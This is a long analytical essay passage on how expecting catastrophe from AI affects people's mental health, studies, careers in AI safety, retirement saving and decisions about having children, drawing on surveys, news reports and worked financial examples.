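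In *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025) examined psychiatric prescriptions for every PhD student in Sweden. Before starting, future students used such medication at about the same rate as similar people with a master's degree. Their use then rose, and in a working-paper version the researchers estimated the increase at 40% by the fifth year, followed by a notable drop. The students fared worse than their peers, and the researchers attributed all of the difference to their time in the programme.

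The Swedish prescription data don't suggest that anxious perfectionists are drawn to doctorates. Anxious people may or may not be drawn to AI risk. The Swedish results make it plausible that insecure, competitive work causes a good part of the burnout and imposter syndrome in Greenberg's survey. But such work can't explain the distress of people like Bella, whose fear has nothing to do with a job in the field.

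### Experiments, fear of nuclear war and population surveys

Experiments that assign reading at random could separate the effect of the belief from the effects of temperament and work. Researchers have run such experiments, but to study opinions rather than distress. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe, large-scale risks from AI, and the researchers compared all participants' views on AI before and after. Field's passages included an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field describes as a vivid and emotionally resonant scenario.

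At the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, the share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their risk estimates rose from 17% to 28%, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Some of those people may have left frightened, and others may have been relieved to be among people who agreed with them. Kestin and Soares could easily have checked with a short mood questionnaire before the talk, after it, and a month later.

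*Knowing too much alone*, a 2026 forum post, uses an analogy with climate scientists to discuss distress among people who expect a catastrophe from AI. Its author had not seen a single study of that distress. Fear of nuclear war may be a closer analogy, because nuclear war might also kill everyone and an ordinary person can do little about it. In the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991, researchers asked pupils at ten Finnish schools how often they had feared nuclear war in the past month, then questioned many of them again in 1995. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) analysed 626 of them, leaving out those who had already used mental health services by 1991.

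Five years later, 24% of those who had never feared nuclear war had symptoms that suggested a common mental disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 32% of those who had feared it less than once a week and 42% of those who had feared it at least weekly. The researchers had also measured general anxiety, self-esteem, recent life events and many other factors at the start. Before they adjusted for temperament, the odds of a disorder were 2.27 times as high in the most fearful group as in the group without fear, and afterwards they were still about twice as high. Pre-existing anxiety, as far as a questionnaire can measure it, therefore explained only a small part of the link.

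That counts against the idea that the frightened people were already anxious. But Poikolainen and colleagues leave open whether the fear caused the later disorders or was an early sign of an unmeasured vulnerability. They also asked pupils about their fear of war, but not how likely they thought war was. A pupil who was sure that war was coming but rarely thought about it would have counted as unafraid. The study is therefore better evidence about how dwelling on a catastrophe may affect people than about the effects of believing that one is coming.

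Surveys that question people only once are even weaker evidence. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) uses a survey of 3,091 adults taken three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Those who feared nuclear war more were more likely to have probable depression (odds ratio 1.22). But depression makes most prospects look bleaker, so the fear could be a cause or a result of the depression.

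Large surveys of anxiety about AI have the same weakness, and most of them cover much more than extinction. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a January 2025 survey of 3,270 German adults, which measured their fear of how AI may change their own lives. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147. Scores were highest among groups such as women, older people, retirees and people with little education, so the typical anxious respondent was very unlike Greenberg's respondents. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed the Saudi public with a single online questionnaire. Uğur and Dursun (2025), who surveyed 1,151 adults for *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, do separate the fear that machines will revolt from the fear of losing a job. Other researchers could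 reuse that distinction, ideally in a study that questions the same people more than once.

### A study that could settle it

Such a study would have to begin before people hold the belief. Researchers could recruit people as they sign up for introductory courses on AI risk and record their anxiety, depression, temperament, job and p(doom). They could repeat these questions every six months for five years and ask how often each person dwells on the subject. Some participants would end up with a high estimate, while others would do the same reading and arrive at a low one, such as 2%. People starting work in animal welfare and new postdocs with no interest in AI could serve as two further comparison groups.

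If the belief causes distress, anxiety should rise after a person's estimate rises, even if she keeps her old job, and fall again if she changes her mind. People who change their minds would be especially informative because their temperament stays much the same. If anxious people are more likely to adopt the belief, future believers should already be more anxious than the others when they sign up. If the work causes the distress, anxiety should rise when the first short contract begins, whatever the person's p(doom). If high stakes cause it, anxiety should rise as much among the animal welfare workers as among the people who go into AI safety, and less among the postdocs.

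Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious anxiety from 20% to 25%. For comparison, all self-described AI safety organisations together had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, according to a 2025 estimate cited by zsolt kelly bene.

Oversubscribed courses could assign places by lottery, so that differences in who chooses to examine the arguments wouldn't explain the results. But if only one in five students came away with a high estimate, an effect of 5 points among them would average 1 point across the class, and detecting it would take more than 25,000 people in each group. Following people who come to their own conclusions is more realistic. Researchers would also have to keep in touch with everyone who leaves the field, since some may leave because of the distress.

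## How do careers and studies change?

A career change is easier to verify than a change of mood, but the reason for it is still self-reported. Some people leave a university or a job because they expect AI to kill everyone, and others because they expect it to take the job they were training for, but both groups may tell their friends that they left because of AI.

### Leaving university

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later dropped out. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in 2025 (quoted in Landymore, *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*). She expected human extinction in a large majority of scenarios. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

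Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, gave Forbes a different reason for leaving college early, one that doesn't depend on anyone dying. He thought artificial general intelligence was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. If so, each year at college takes a year off an already short career.

Jurković himself stayed in college, but he writes in *College life with short AGI timelines* that he would probably have left by his third year if he hadn't been an international student who needed a degree to remain in the United States. He counts about ten students in Boston who dropped out or took leave because of AGI over three years, and more than 100 who were considering work on AI safety. These figures come from one insider, and some of the ten may return, but they suggest that most students stay enrolled even where many of their friends take the risk seriously.

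Some of those who stay change how they study. Jurković avoided nearly every time-consuming course and designed his own major, which he thinks freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. This is a milder form of giving up long training because its benefits would come too late. Jurković now thinks he overdid it slightly, since his job requires statistics that he skipped.

After finishing one year of university, a student in Atlanta wrote *Arguments for and against me dropping out* to get advice. The student estimates having put about 65% of their capacity into coursework in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expects to put in about 15% in the next. The student's belief in short AI timelines is one reason for leaving, but the student calls it "pretty unprincipled" and also complains about the teaching quality. People with several reasons to leave may not know which one is decisive.

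Other students worry only about work. In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 writes about considering leaving because existing AI might already make the job market extremely competitive. A student with this worry could switch to another subject, but that would not help someone who expects AI to kill them. In the discussion *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a person who had left university because of AI advised others to stay. They argued that AI might progress much more slowly than expected, and that once it could do all "brain work" it might do physical work as well.

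### Leaving companies and campaigning

Jacob Coxon gave up valuable equity when he left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Gizmodo reported that Mrinank Sharma, who also resigned from the company, wrote that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, not just AI or bioweapons, so his resignation is weaker evidence of how a high estimate of AI risk affects a career. Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. People who think AI may kill everyone still have to decide whether they can do more about it inside a company or outside.

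Guido Reichstadter, who had owned a jewellery business in Florida, told Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, that he put a 20-year career on hold in 2022 and moved to San Francisco to warn people about advanced AI. In September 2025, aged 45, he stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters and asked to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that his life and his children's lives were at risk from what the company was building, and that Amodei had admitted this.

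Michaël Trazzi then began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asks the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it will stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agree to stop too. In November 2026, a protester using the name Elliot Callender began another fast outside Anthropic. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Callender wants the company to stop developing AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

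Few people with high estimates of AI risk take drastic measures. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent campaigners think the problem is and how open they are to such measures. Someone who puts the risk at 50% may still doubt that a hunger strike would lower it, so the gap doesn't show that campaigners are insincere.

In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027* (2026), Jurković imagines sitting in protest outside a government building with a sign that reads, in part, "AI might kill me before I enter the job market". The sign also says that if AI doesn't kill him, it might automate every job. He would first talk to his parents and consider the effect on his education, because AI timelines might turn out to be long.

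### Getting into AI safety

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. They talked about catastrophic risk, but also about wanting to put their experience to good use, and some said that becoming a parent had strengthened their sense of responsibility. Recent job losses in government, nonprofits and big technology companies had also left experienced people looking for work, so not all of them gave up a secure job because of their beliefs about AI risk. Most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article about problems with hiring, which probably attracted people whose search was going badly.

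Researchers often enter the field through a fellowship, a short paid placement with a mentor. The best known is MATS, whose autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month plus housing. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, has shortened its application form because the time spent on it is a meaningful burden for many applicants.

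The forum user who compared AI safety with academia gave MATS's recent acceptance rate as 4–7%. That range seems to come from two ways of calculating the rate for summer 2025, when MATS accepted 4.3% of people who started an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage.

Rejection is limited evidence about an applicant's ability. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings mentors later gave and found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. However, mentors rated only admitted applicants, so applications may separate strong from weak candidates better across the whole pool.

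Getting a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job afterwards. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the roughly 1,100 staff of self-described AI safety organisations. These figures don't show how many fellows compete for each job, because some fellowships are part-time, some people do more than one, and AI companies and governments also hire safety researchers. But fellows clearly far outnumber openings at those organisations.

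It is harder to find out how many of them get a stable job. The same forum user gave several figures, and the table shows what follows from them.

| Figure in the forum comment | Where it comes from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards | A dataset of 647 people from nine programmes | It includes current fellows, who have had no time to start another |
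| About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety | MATS's own recruitment and alumni reports | It doesn't separate permanent jobs from grants and short contracts |
| 17% of former MATS fellows were unemployed five months after an extension | A MATS follow-up of one cohort | The group had 18 people, so 17% is three of them |

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* describes the dataset, and the 80% figure appears in MATS's call for applications for summer 2026. A separate MATS alumni survey doesn't settle the matter. Its table lists 94% of respondents from the most recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, while its text gives a range of 50% to over 80% for AI safety organisations. MATS warns that the survey attracted its more successful alumni.

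Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a study comparing its participants with rejected applicants. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she points out that people this motivated might have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster. Someone about to give up a job would learn most from what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place, and the programmes already have those applicants' names and scores.

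Experienced applicants face similar odds. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. For someone who expects superhuman AI in five years, eight months is 13% of the remaining time. Many posts still stay empty for months. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacks senior people to supervise newcomers, so organisations wait for candidates who need little supervision.

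### Whether to finish a degree

Suppose Mina is 20 and has three years of study left. In this invented example, she pays no tuition and could earn $35,000 a year without a degree or $55,000 with one. If she stays in school, she gives up $105,000 in wages and then earns an extra $20,000 a year until her degree stops mattering, either because AI has automated her work or because everyone is dead. She breaks even a little over eight years from now.

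Mina may care less about pay than about reducing the risk. If she already has an offer of useful work, leaving gives her three more years to do it. The last column of the table shows how much more she would have to achieve per year with the degree to make staying worthwhile.

| Degree stops mattering in | Effect of finishing on lifetime pay | Years of work if she leaves, or stays | Degree must multiply her yearly output by |
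|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −$65,000 | 5 or 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | +$35,000 | 10 or 7 | 1.4 |
| 24 years | +$315,000 | 24 or 21 | 1.1 |
| 40 years | +$635,000 | 40 or 37 | 1.1 |

The 24-year row corresponds to 2050, the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. If Mina considers only pay and thinks the date is either 5 or 40 years away, she should leave only if she gives the 5-year case a probability above 91%. Discounting future money by 5% a year lowers that threshold to about 75%.

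A high p(doom) hardly changes the result if the timeline is long. If Mina expects to work for 40 years and thinks there is a 15% chance of extinction, spread evenly over that period, her expected gain from finishing falls from $635,000 to about $575,000. Dropping out would make financial sense only if she expected a short timeline.

She will miss the $65,000 she loses by staying more if she expects to lose her job than if she expects to die in five years. It may be among the last money she earns if she loses her job, whereas if she dies it is worth only what she would have done with it in those five years.

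Mina has a much stronger case for leaving university if she wants to work on AI risk and thinks there are five years left, but only if she has a role to go to. When friends asked Jurković whether they should drop out, he asked, "Drop out to do what?" He encouraged those who had a full-time role in AI safety and was hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for a job. He argues that university is a good place to wait, because a student can keep applying without leaving a gap in her CV. Mina could be applying for a long time, since acceptance rates are around 5%.

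She could also take a year's leave. If she earns $35,000 that year, finds nothing better and returns, she loses about $20,000 over a 40-year career, or $55,000 if she earns nothing during the leave. Leaving for good would cost her $635,000 in the same future. A student with a visa or a scholarship may not be able to take leave, and universities' rules differ, so she should get the right to return in writing.

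Being able to return to school matters more because forecasts change so much. Jurković's median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years when he started college to 3 years in his final year, and later rose to 5. Mina could easily change her mind twice before she graduates.

Another possible compromise is to stay enrolled but put less and less effort into courses, as the Atlanta student did. A student who already gives her courses only 15% of her effort would gain much less time by leaving than the table assumes. One reader recommended moving to an easier subject and keeping the degree as insurance against longer timelines. This would probably require little sacrifice from Mina too, unless her offer required her to move to another city.

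### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours announced in April 2025 that it would focus more on AGI, but said that not everyone trying to do the most good with their career should work on AI. In 2026, its co-founder Benjamin Todd published a completely revised edition of its career guide. In a May interview with Qureshi, he described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to plan for the shortest. A senior official can use her influence now, while a new graduate may have more to offer after building skills for several years.

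Todd thinks people can move into the field within months. He suggests reading the essential material, taking a short course, asking people at organisations how to help, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers. Organisations need people in operations, communications and policy as well as researchers. His advice on applying is sensible, but "months" is probably optimistic for many people, given an eight-month hiring process and 670 applicants for one post. Todd also recommends donating, explaining the issue to others and building political support. Dorota could do all of these without giving up teaching chemistry.

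For people worried about their jobs, he recommends skills that are hard to automate with AI or that make AI more useful. He doesn't think a student who could become a consultant should retrain as a plumber, because office jobs still pay much more and trade wages may take a long time to catch up. Someone undecided between college and a trade now has a stronger reason to choose the trade.

Critics within the field think that recruiters pay too little attention to what happens to people after placement. According to the forum post about burnout at an AI safety residency, programmes can easily count applications, career changes and placements, but have more trouble noticing that someone has a bad manager, hates her new city or leaves after six months. One resident arrived with good connections and plans for a major life change, burned out quickly and moved back towards a conventional career.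 A programme that tracked people only until placement would also miss those who considered cutting back or leaving, as 45% of Greenberg's respondents had.

The post's author complains that people in mid-career have more to lose, often including a partner's job and a settled home, and that introductions and grants are little use to them without a job that needs their skills. The author does not want less recruitment. In a comment on the hiring article, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety.

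## Does it make sense to stop saving for retirement?

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He told The Atlantic that he doesn't put money in his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). By October 2026, he hadn't contributed in a decade and put the chance that humanity wouldn't last another ten years at more than 50% (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026), published the next day, described this as certainty. But someone who puts the risk at 60% still sees a 40% chance that humanity survives and that they may need the money in old age.

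Futurism misreported Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, more seriously, writing that he too expected humanity to be gone by his retirement. He had told Wong that he expected everything to be fully automated by then, "if we're around", which allows for extinction without predicting it. He had given a more practical reason in 2023, in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*. He thought the chance of a catastrophe in the longer run was substantial, and he wanted money he could get at quickly if one came, which implies that he was planning to survive it.

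At a party in London in 2022, an AI alignment researcher told another guest that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The guest, who later settled on a p(doom) of about 20%, spent weeks wondering whether to pay in less. When the guest wrote about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions, while another regretted having paid in any money.

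Others save less because they expect AI to change the world without ending it. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for college for their children, then aged 8 and 6, because they expected AI to become smarter than most humans. They spent some of the money on an extra, very expensive holiday. Their forecast is a good reason not to open a college account but a weaker reason to take the holiday, since children who can't earn a living from their education may need their parents' money more. Elon Musk goes further in Fortune's *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, arguing that people don't need to save for retirement because AI will make everyone rich.

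It is hard to say how many people with high estimates of AI risk have stopped saving for retirement. On November 18, 2026, Annapurna (2026) asked *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many people have short timelines. The first two people to answer both argued against stopping, and one had become more careful with money. Two replies are weak evidence, and people who have stopped saving may not want to say so.

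### What a saved dollar is worth

Suppose Dorota is now 37 and plans to retire at 67. To work out whether saving makes sense, she can turn her total risk into a hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. If the total risk over T years is p and the yearly chance stays constant, the hazard rate is h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T). At a return of 4% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $3.24 in 30 years. Its survival-weighted value is that amount multiplied by her chance of being alive to spend it.

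| Risk of extinction over 30 years | Hazard rate per year | Value of $1 saved | Value if an employer adds $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.5% | $2.76 | $5.51 |
| 20% | 0.7% | $2.59 | $5.19 |
| 50% | 2.3% | $1.62 | $3.24 |
| 90% | 7.4% | $0.32 | $0.65 |

Saving is better than spending when the expected value of a saved dollar is above $1. Without an employer's contribution, this is true for any total risk below 69%. Dorota's 15% estimate reduces the expected value of her savings by 15%, which is less than the effect of a fall in the return from 4% to 3%. She is right to keep paying into her pension.

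The table assumes that an extra dollar is as useful to her at 67 as at 37, and that she doesn't mind waiting for it. If she discounts later benefits by 2% a year, the threshold falls from 69% to 44%. The table also leaves out her chance of dying before 67 from causes unrelated to AI. And it counts every catastrophe as extinction, although people who survived one might badly need savings.

The value of saving also depends on when the risk occurs. If Soares's "better than even" means exactly 50% over ten years, the risk is 6.7% a year. If that annual rate continues, the risk over 30 years is 87.5% and a saved dollar is worth $0.41. If the world is instead safe once it gets through the first ten years, the 30-year risk stays at 50% and the same dollar is worth $1.62. So two people who agree with Soares about the next decade could reasonably disagree about whether to save in a 401(k), depending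 on what they expect after that.

The calculation so far is about one extra dollar. It doesn't settle whether to stop saving altogether, because a person with no savings would find her first dollars at 67 very useful. Suppose Dorota divides a fixed sum between her working years and retirement, has no other income in old age, and benefits equally from every doubling of her spending, which economists call logarithmic utility. If her chance of surviving to retirement is s, she should set aside a share s/(1+s) for retirement. With no risk of extinction, she would set aside half. The share falls to 44% at a 20% risk, 33% at a 50% risk and 9% at a 90% risk, and reaches zero only if she is certain to die before retirement.

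A state pension weakens this argument because it already pays for the most useful things. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and can count on a decent pension may have good reason to save nothing more. At 20% or even 50%, the sensible change is to save somewhat less.

One person who replied to Annapurna argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. That's true, but on the same assumptions she should set aside about 17% of the sum, a third of what she would otherwise save.

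### Matching contributions and early access

Many American employers match some of what an employee puts into a 401(k). Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, counts the lost match as the first cost of following Soares's example. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, the threshold in Dorota's calculation rises from 69% to 85%.

An employer's 401(k) match can be worth having even for an employee who expects to die long before 67. Americans who withdraw money from a 401(k) before age 59½ usually owe income tax plus a 10% penalty. An employee who pays 24% tax keeps $0.76 of a dollar taken as salary. If she puts that dollar in her 401(k) instead, gets a matching dollar and withdraws both when she changes jobs, she keeps $1.32. Whether she can do this depends on her plan, because some employers take back the match if an employee leaves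 too soon, and many don't allow withdrawals while she still works there.

Without a match, the same withdrawal would leave her $0.66, less than if she had never saved the dollar. *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) instead recommends a Roth 401(k), which holds money that has already been taxed. After moving the money to a Roth IRA, a similar account not tied to an employer, people can withdraw what they put in without further tax or penalty. After five years, there are also some ways to withdraw the growth early. Meanwhile, the account has some protection in bankruptcy, and means tests for benefits generally ignore it. The withdrawal rules address much of Hendrycks's worry about locking money away, though a disaster that closed the banks would also cut him off from an ordinary account.

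Accessible savings are especially useful to someone who wants to work on AI safety, where hiring can take eight months and many contracts are short. They might reasonably save a year's living costs before contributing more to their pension than their employer will match. Expecting an unstable income is reason enough to do this, even with a low p(doom).

If she stops saving and turns out to be wrong, the cost depends on how soon she changes her mind. Someone who saves $300 a month for 30 years at a 4% real return has about $202,000 at the end. Withdrawing 4% of that each year would add about $670 a month to the average retiree's Social Security check, which Tiarsmith gives as $2,095. If she skips the first five years and then resumes, she has $18,000 more to spend in those years and about $52,000 less at retirement, which is unpleasant but not ruinous. Never resuming would cost her the whole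 $202,000, so someone who stops should at least set a date to reconsider.

### If AI changes what money is worth

The weakest assumption here is probably the steady 4% return. People with high estimates of AI risk expect AI either to end the world or to transform it, and in a transformed world savings could be worth a fortune or nothing.

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people should save less if they expect either to die soon, because they would have little use for savings, or to be much richer later, because they would rather spend more now. If enough people thought this way, lenders would demand higher interest. With an annual hazard rate of 2.3%, for example, they would need about 6.4% interest to match a 4% return with no risk. Low interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years suggest that investors expect neither outcome for decades, though they may be badly wrong.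 For a believer who thinks they are wrong, these rates don't compensate for the risk that she will never get to use her savings.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth only gives people more of what they already have, the rich of the future will gain little from an extra dollar. But AI might also make it possible to buy things that aren't for sale today, such as decades of extra health, and a person might well give up a holiday to pay for those.

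Readers of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* had a similar dispute. The guide advises people in their thirties or younger that they are usually better off spending a dollar today than after 2050. One reader, Eli, was unsure. If $1,000 invested now became $1,000,000 by 2040, and there were better things to buy, he would probably rather invest it. But he also thought money might be worthless by then, so he couldn't say whether to take a trip to Italy.

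The guide's author replied that many goods would become so cheap that people would run out of time to enjoy them before they ran out of money, and that governments would limit what the rich could buy. Small investors would also need AI to make shareholders vastly richer than everyone else and the largest shareholders to leave the small ones alone, which would be an oddly precise distribution of power. I find this last point fairly persuasive against saving to own part of a galaxy, but much less so against saving to pay the rent after losing a job.

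Suppose a hypothetical saver, Dorota, puts extinction within 30 years at 50%. She gives a 20% chance to a world much like today's, 20% to one so rich that an extra dollar makes no difference, and 10% to one in which AI has taken most jobs and investments have grown ten times as much as usual. A saved dollar is worth $3.89 on average, and $3.24 of that comes from the 10% scenario. If the winners in that scenario confiscate everyone else's investments, the dollar is worth only $0.65. Whether she should save depends on her view of one unlikely scenario, about which she has almost no evidence.

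*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) makes a formal case for saving more. In its economic model, AI systems take over human work, and households that are wealthier when the systems arrive get a larger share of the AI labour. Households that expect this compete to build up wealth beforehand. The conclusion depends on this rule for dividing AI labour, which is an assumption about future politics as well as economics.

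Someone persuaded by this might buy shares in AI companies, which would do well in the futures where her wages did badly. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) explains why this protection is only partial. Ordinary households can buy publicly traded AI shares but not the private stakes that may capture much of the gain. The paper's model also includes the possibility of extinction, in which case shares would pay nothing.

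An op-ed in TribLive takes the third position, that AI is no reason to change one's plans. AI may be a useful tool that raises productivity slowly. In that case the market could fall and take years to recover, and governments would struggle to pay for the benefits they have promised, so people would need savings. The op-ed dismisses extinction as a possibility that shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy. The table supports that conclusion for a reader who puts the risk at 2% or even 20%, but a reader at 90% would need an argument that her estimate is wrong.

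### Betting on the end of the world

Some critics take ordinary saving as a sign that believers in high AI risk don't mean what they say. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who gave AI a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement, and the professor dodged the question. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how the professor lived. The challenge is fair at 99%, because a dollar saved for those ten years is worth about 1.5 cents after weighting by the chance of survival. It would be unfair to Dorota, because someone with her estimate of 15% ought to keep saving.

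Critics also invite believers to bet on extinction. An ordinary bet is useless to a believer, because if she wins, nobody will be left to pay her and she will have nothing to spend the money on. The doubter can solve this by paying first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers, who must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity is still here.

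A bet of this kind is effectively a loan. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise invest at 4%, the deal favours him as long as he thinks the chance of extinction before repayment is above about 17%. Accepting it therefore doesn't show whether someone puts that chance at 20% or 95%. Someone at 95% should be willing to promise more than $3,000 in return for $100 today, but a doubter would be foolish to assume that the borrower could pay.

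Another suggestion, from the economist Tyler Cowen, is that people who expect AI to cause human extinction bet on a fall in the stock market. The bet helps them only if prices fall early enough for them to spend the winnings. If AI companies prosper until shortly before extinction, people who made the bet will lose money even though they were right about extinction, so someone can sincerely expect extinction and still refuse the bet.

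### What worried people do with their money

The best recent data on AI and saving are about job loss. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses questions added to a Federal Reserve survey of about 1,300 American household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect this, after adjusting for income, age, recent saving and other differences.

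Economists would usually predict the opposite, since people who fear losing their income have a reason to save more. The worried workers may already have been short of money. In 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of the rest. Chapleau and colleagues also measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did. Nothing in the results suggests that workers were giving up on the future. *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most* (Fore, 2026) reports a survey in which 51% of Generation Z feared AI would shrink their retirement savings, again by disrupting their careers.

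Research on nuclear war comes closer to the fear of extinction. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) compared the American private saving rate after the Second World War with two measures of the perceived threat, the amount of press coverage and the setting of the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists move towards midnight when they think the danger has grown. Saving was substantially lower when the threat seemed greater. Slemrod didn't regard this as conclusive. The data cover one country over a few decades, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the pattern.

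Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, therefore used telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to save and planned to save less. The link remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is better evidence than the national figures, though it has the usual weakness of surveys that question people only once.

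At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher, yet Americans as a whole went on saving. Many would have expected to survive such a war, so their answers aren't comparable with Soares's.

*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) studied people whose belief was much stronger and came with a date. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, had announced that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011, and his network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising it. Journalists reported that some followers were emptying their bank accounts or winding down their businesses. On two Sundays that May, the economists offered people at a table outside Camping's Bible study in California a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same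 offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't set a date.

Offered $5 now or more money later, the 29 Adventists typically wanted $7 to wait, which is roughly what people ask for in laboratory studies. All but one of the 23 Family Radio followers preferred the $5 to any later amount, even $500. If those 22 were otherwise as patient as the Adventists, turning down $500 implies that they put the chance of the world ending first above 98%. The choices were private, and each person had either a 6% or a 50% chance of receiving what they chose. The followers were just as firm at the higher chance, so they don't seem to have been feigning their belief.

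The sample was small, and about half of those approached declined to take part after reading the consent form. The researchers also couldn't offer enough money to test whether anyone would waver. Still, the study is good evidence that some people will give up money for a belief about the end of the world. When May 21 passed, followers on an online message board proposed one new date after another, until Camping declared on May 23 that a spiritual judgment had occurred.

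Believers in AI risk are in one respect more like the Adventists, who on average gave a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come within their lifetimes. Spread evenly over 40 years, that is about 0.1% for any four-week period, which would add less than a cent to the $7 they asked for. An economist who offered Dorota the same choice would therefore learn about her patience but not her p(doom).

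## How does the belief affect decisions about children?

People with high estimates of AI risk have come to opposite decisions about children. These decisions are harder to reverse than a decision to stop paying into a pension, since someone who starts again five years later can make up much of the loss.

### What people decide

One essayist thinks AI is more likely than not to kill everyone within 20 years. He had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's, but now doesn't expect to have children. Even if humanity survives, he expects the world to change so much that family life as he pictured it will exist only in simulations, and he thinks it would be wrong to create conscious children and keep them in a copy of our worse world. One reader told him that he simply didn't want a family, since he had a better than 90% chance of being able to raise one. They disagreed mainly about the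 risk, as she put the chance of his family dying in the next 20 years far below 1%.

A parent in another online discussion stopped at one child after raising their estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%. This case is unusually informative because the decision followed a change in the estimate. Other people are waiting. One looks forward to becoming a parent once AI has made the world safe and healthy. Another had always wanted children and had decided to plan for the futures in which the world survives, but found the prospect distressing as the time to start a family came closer.

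One person advises anyone who wants children to have them sooner. The person argues that the rewards are then more likely to come in time, and that parents of older children will have more attention to spare if AI brings rapid changes that demand a lot of it. The advice doesn't report what the person did.

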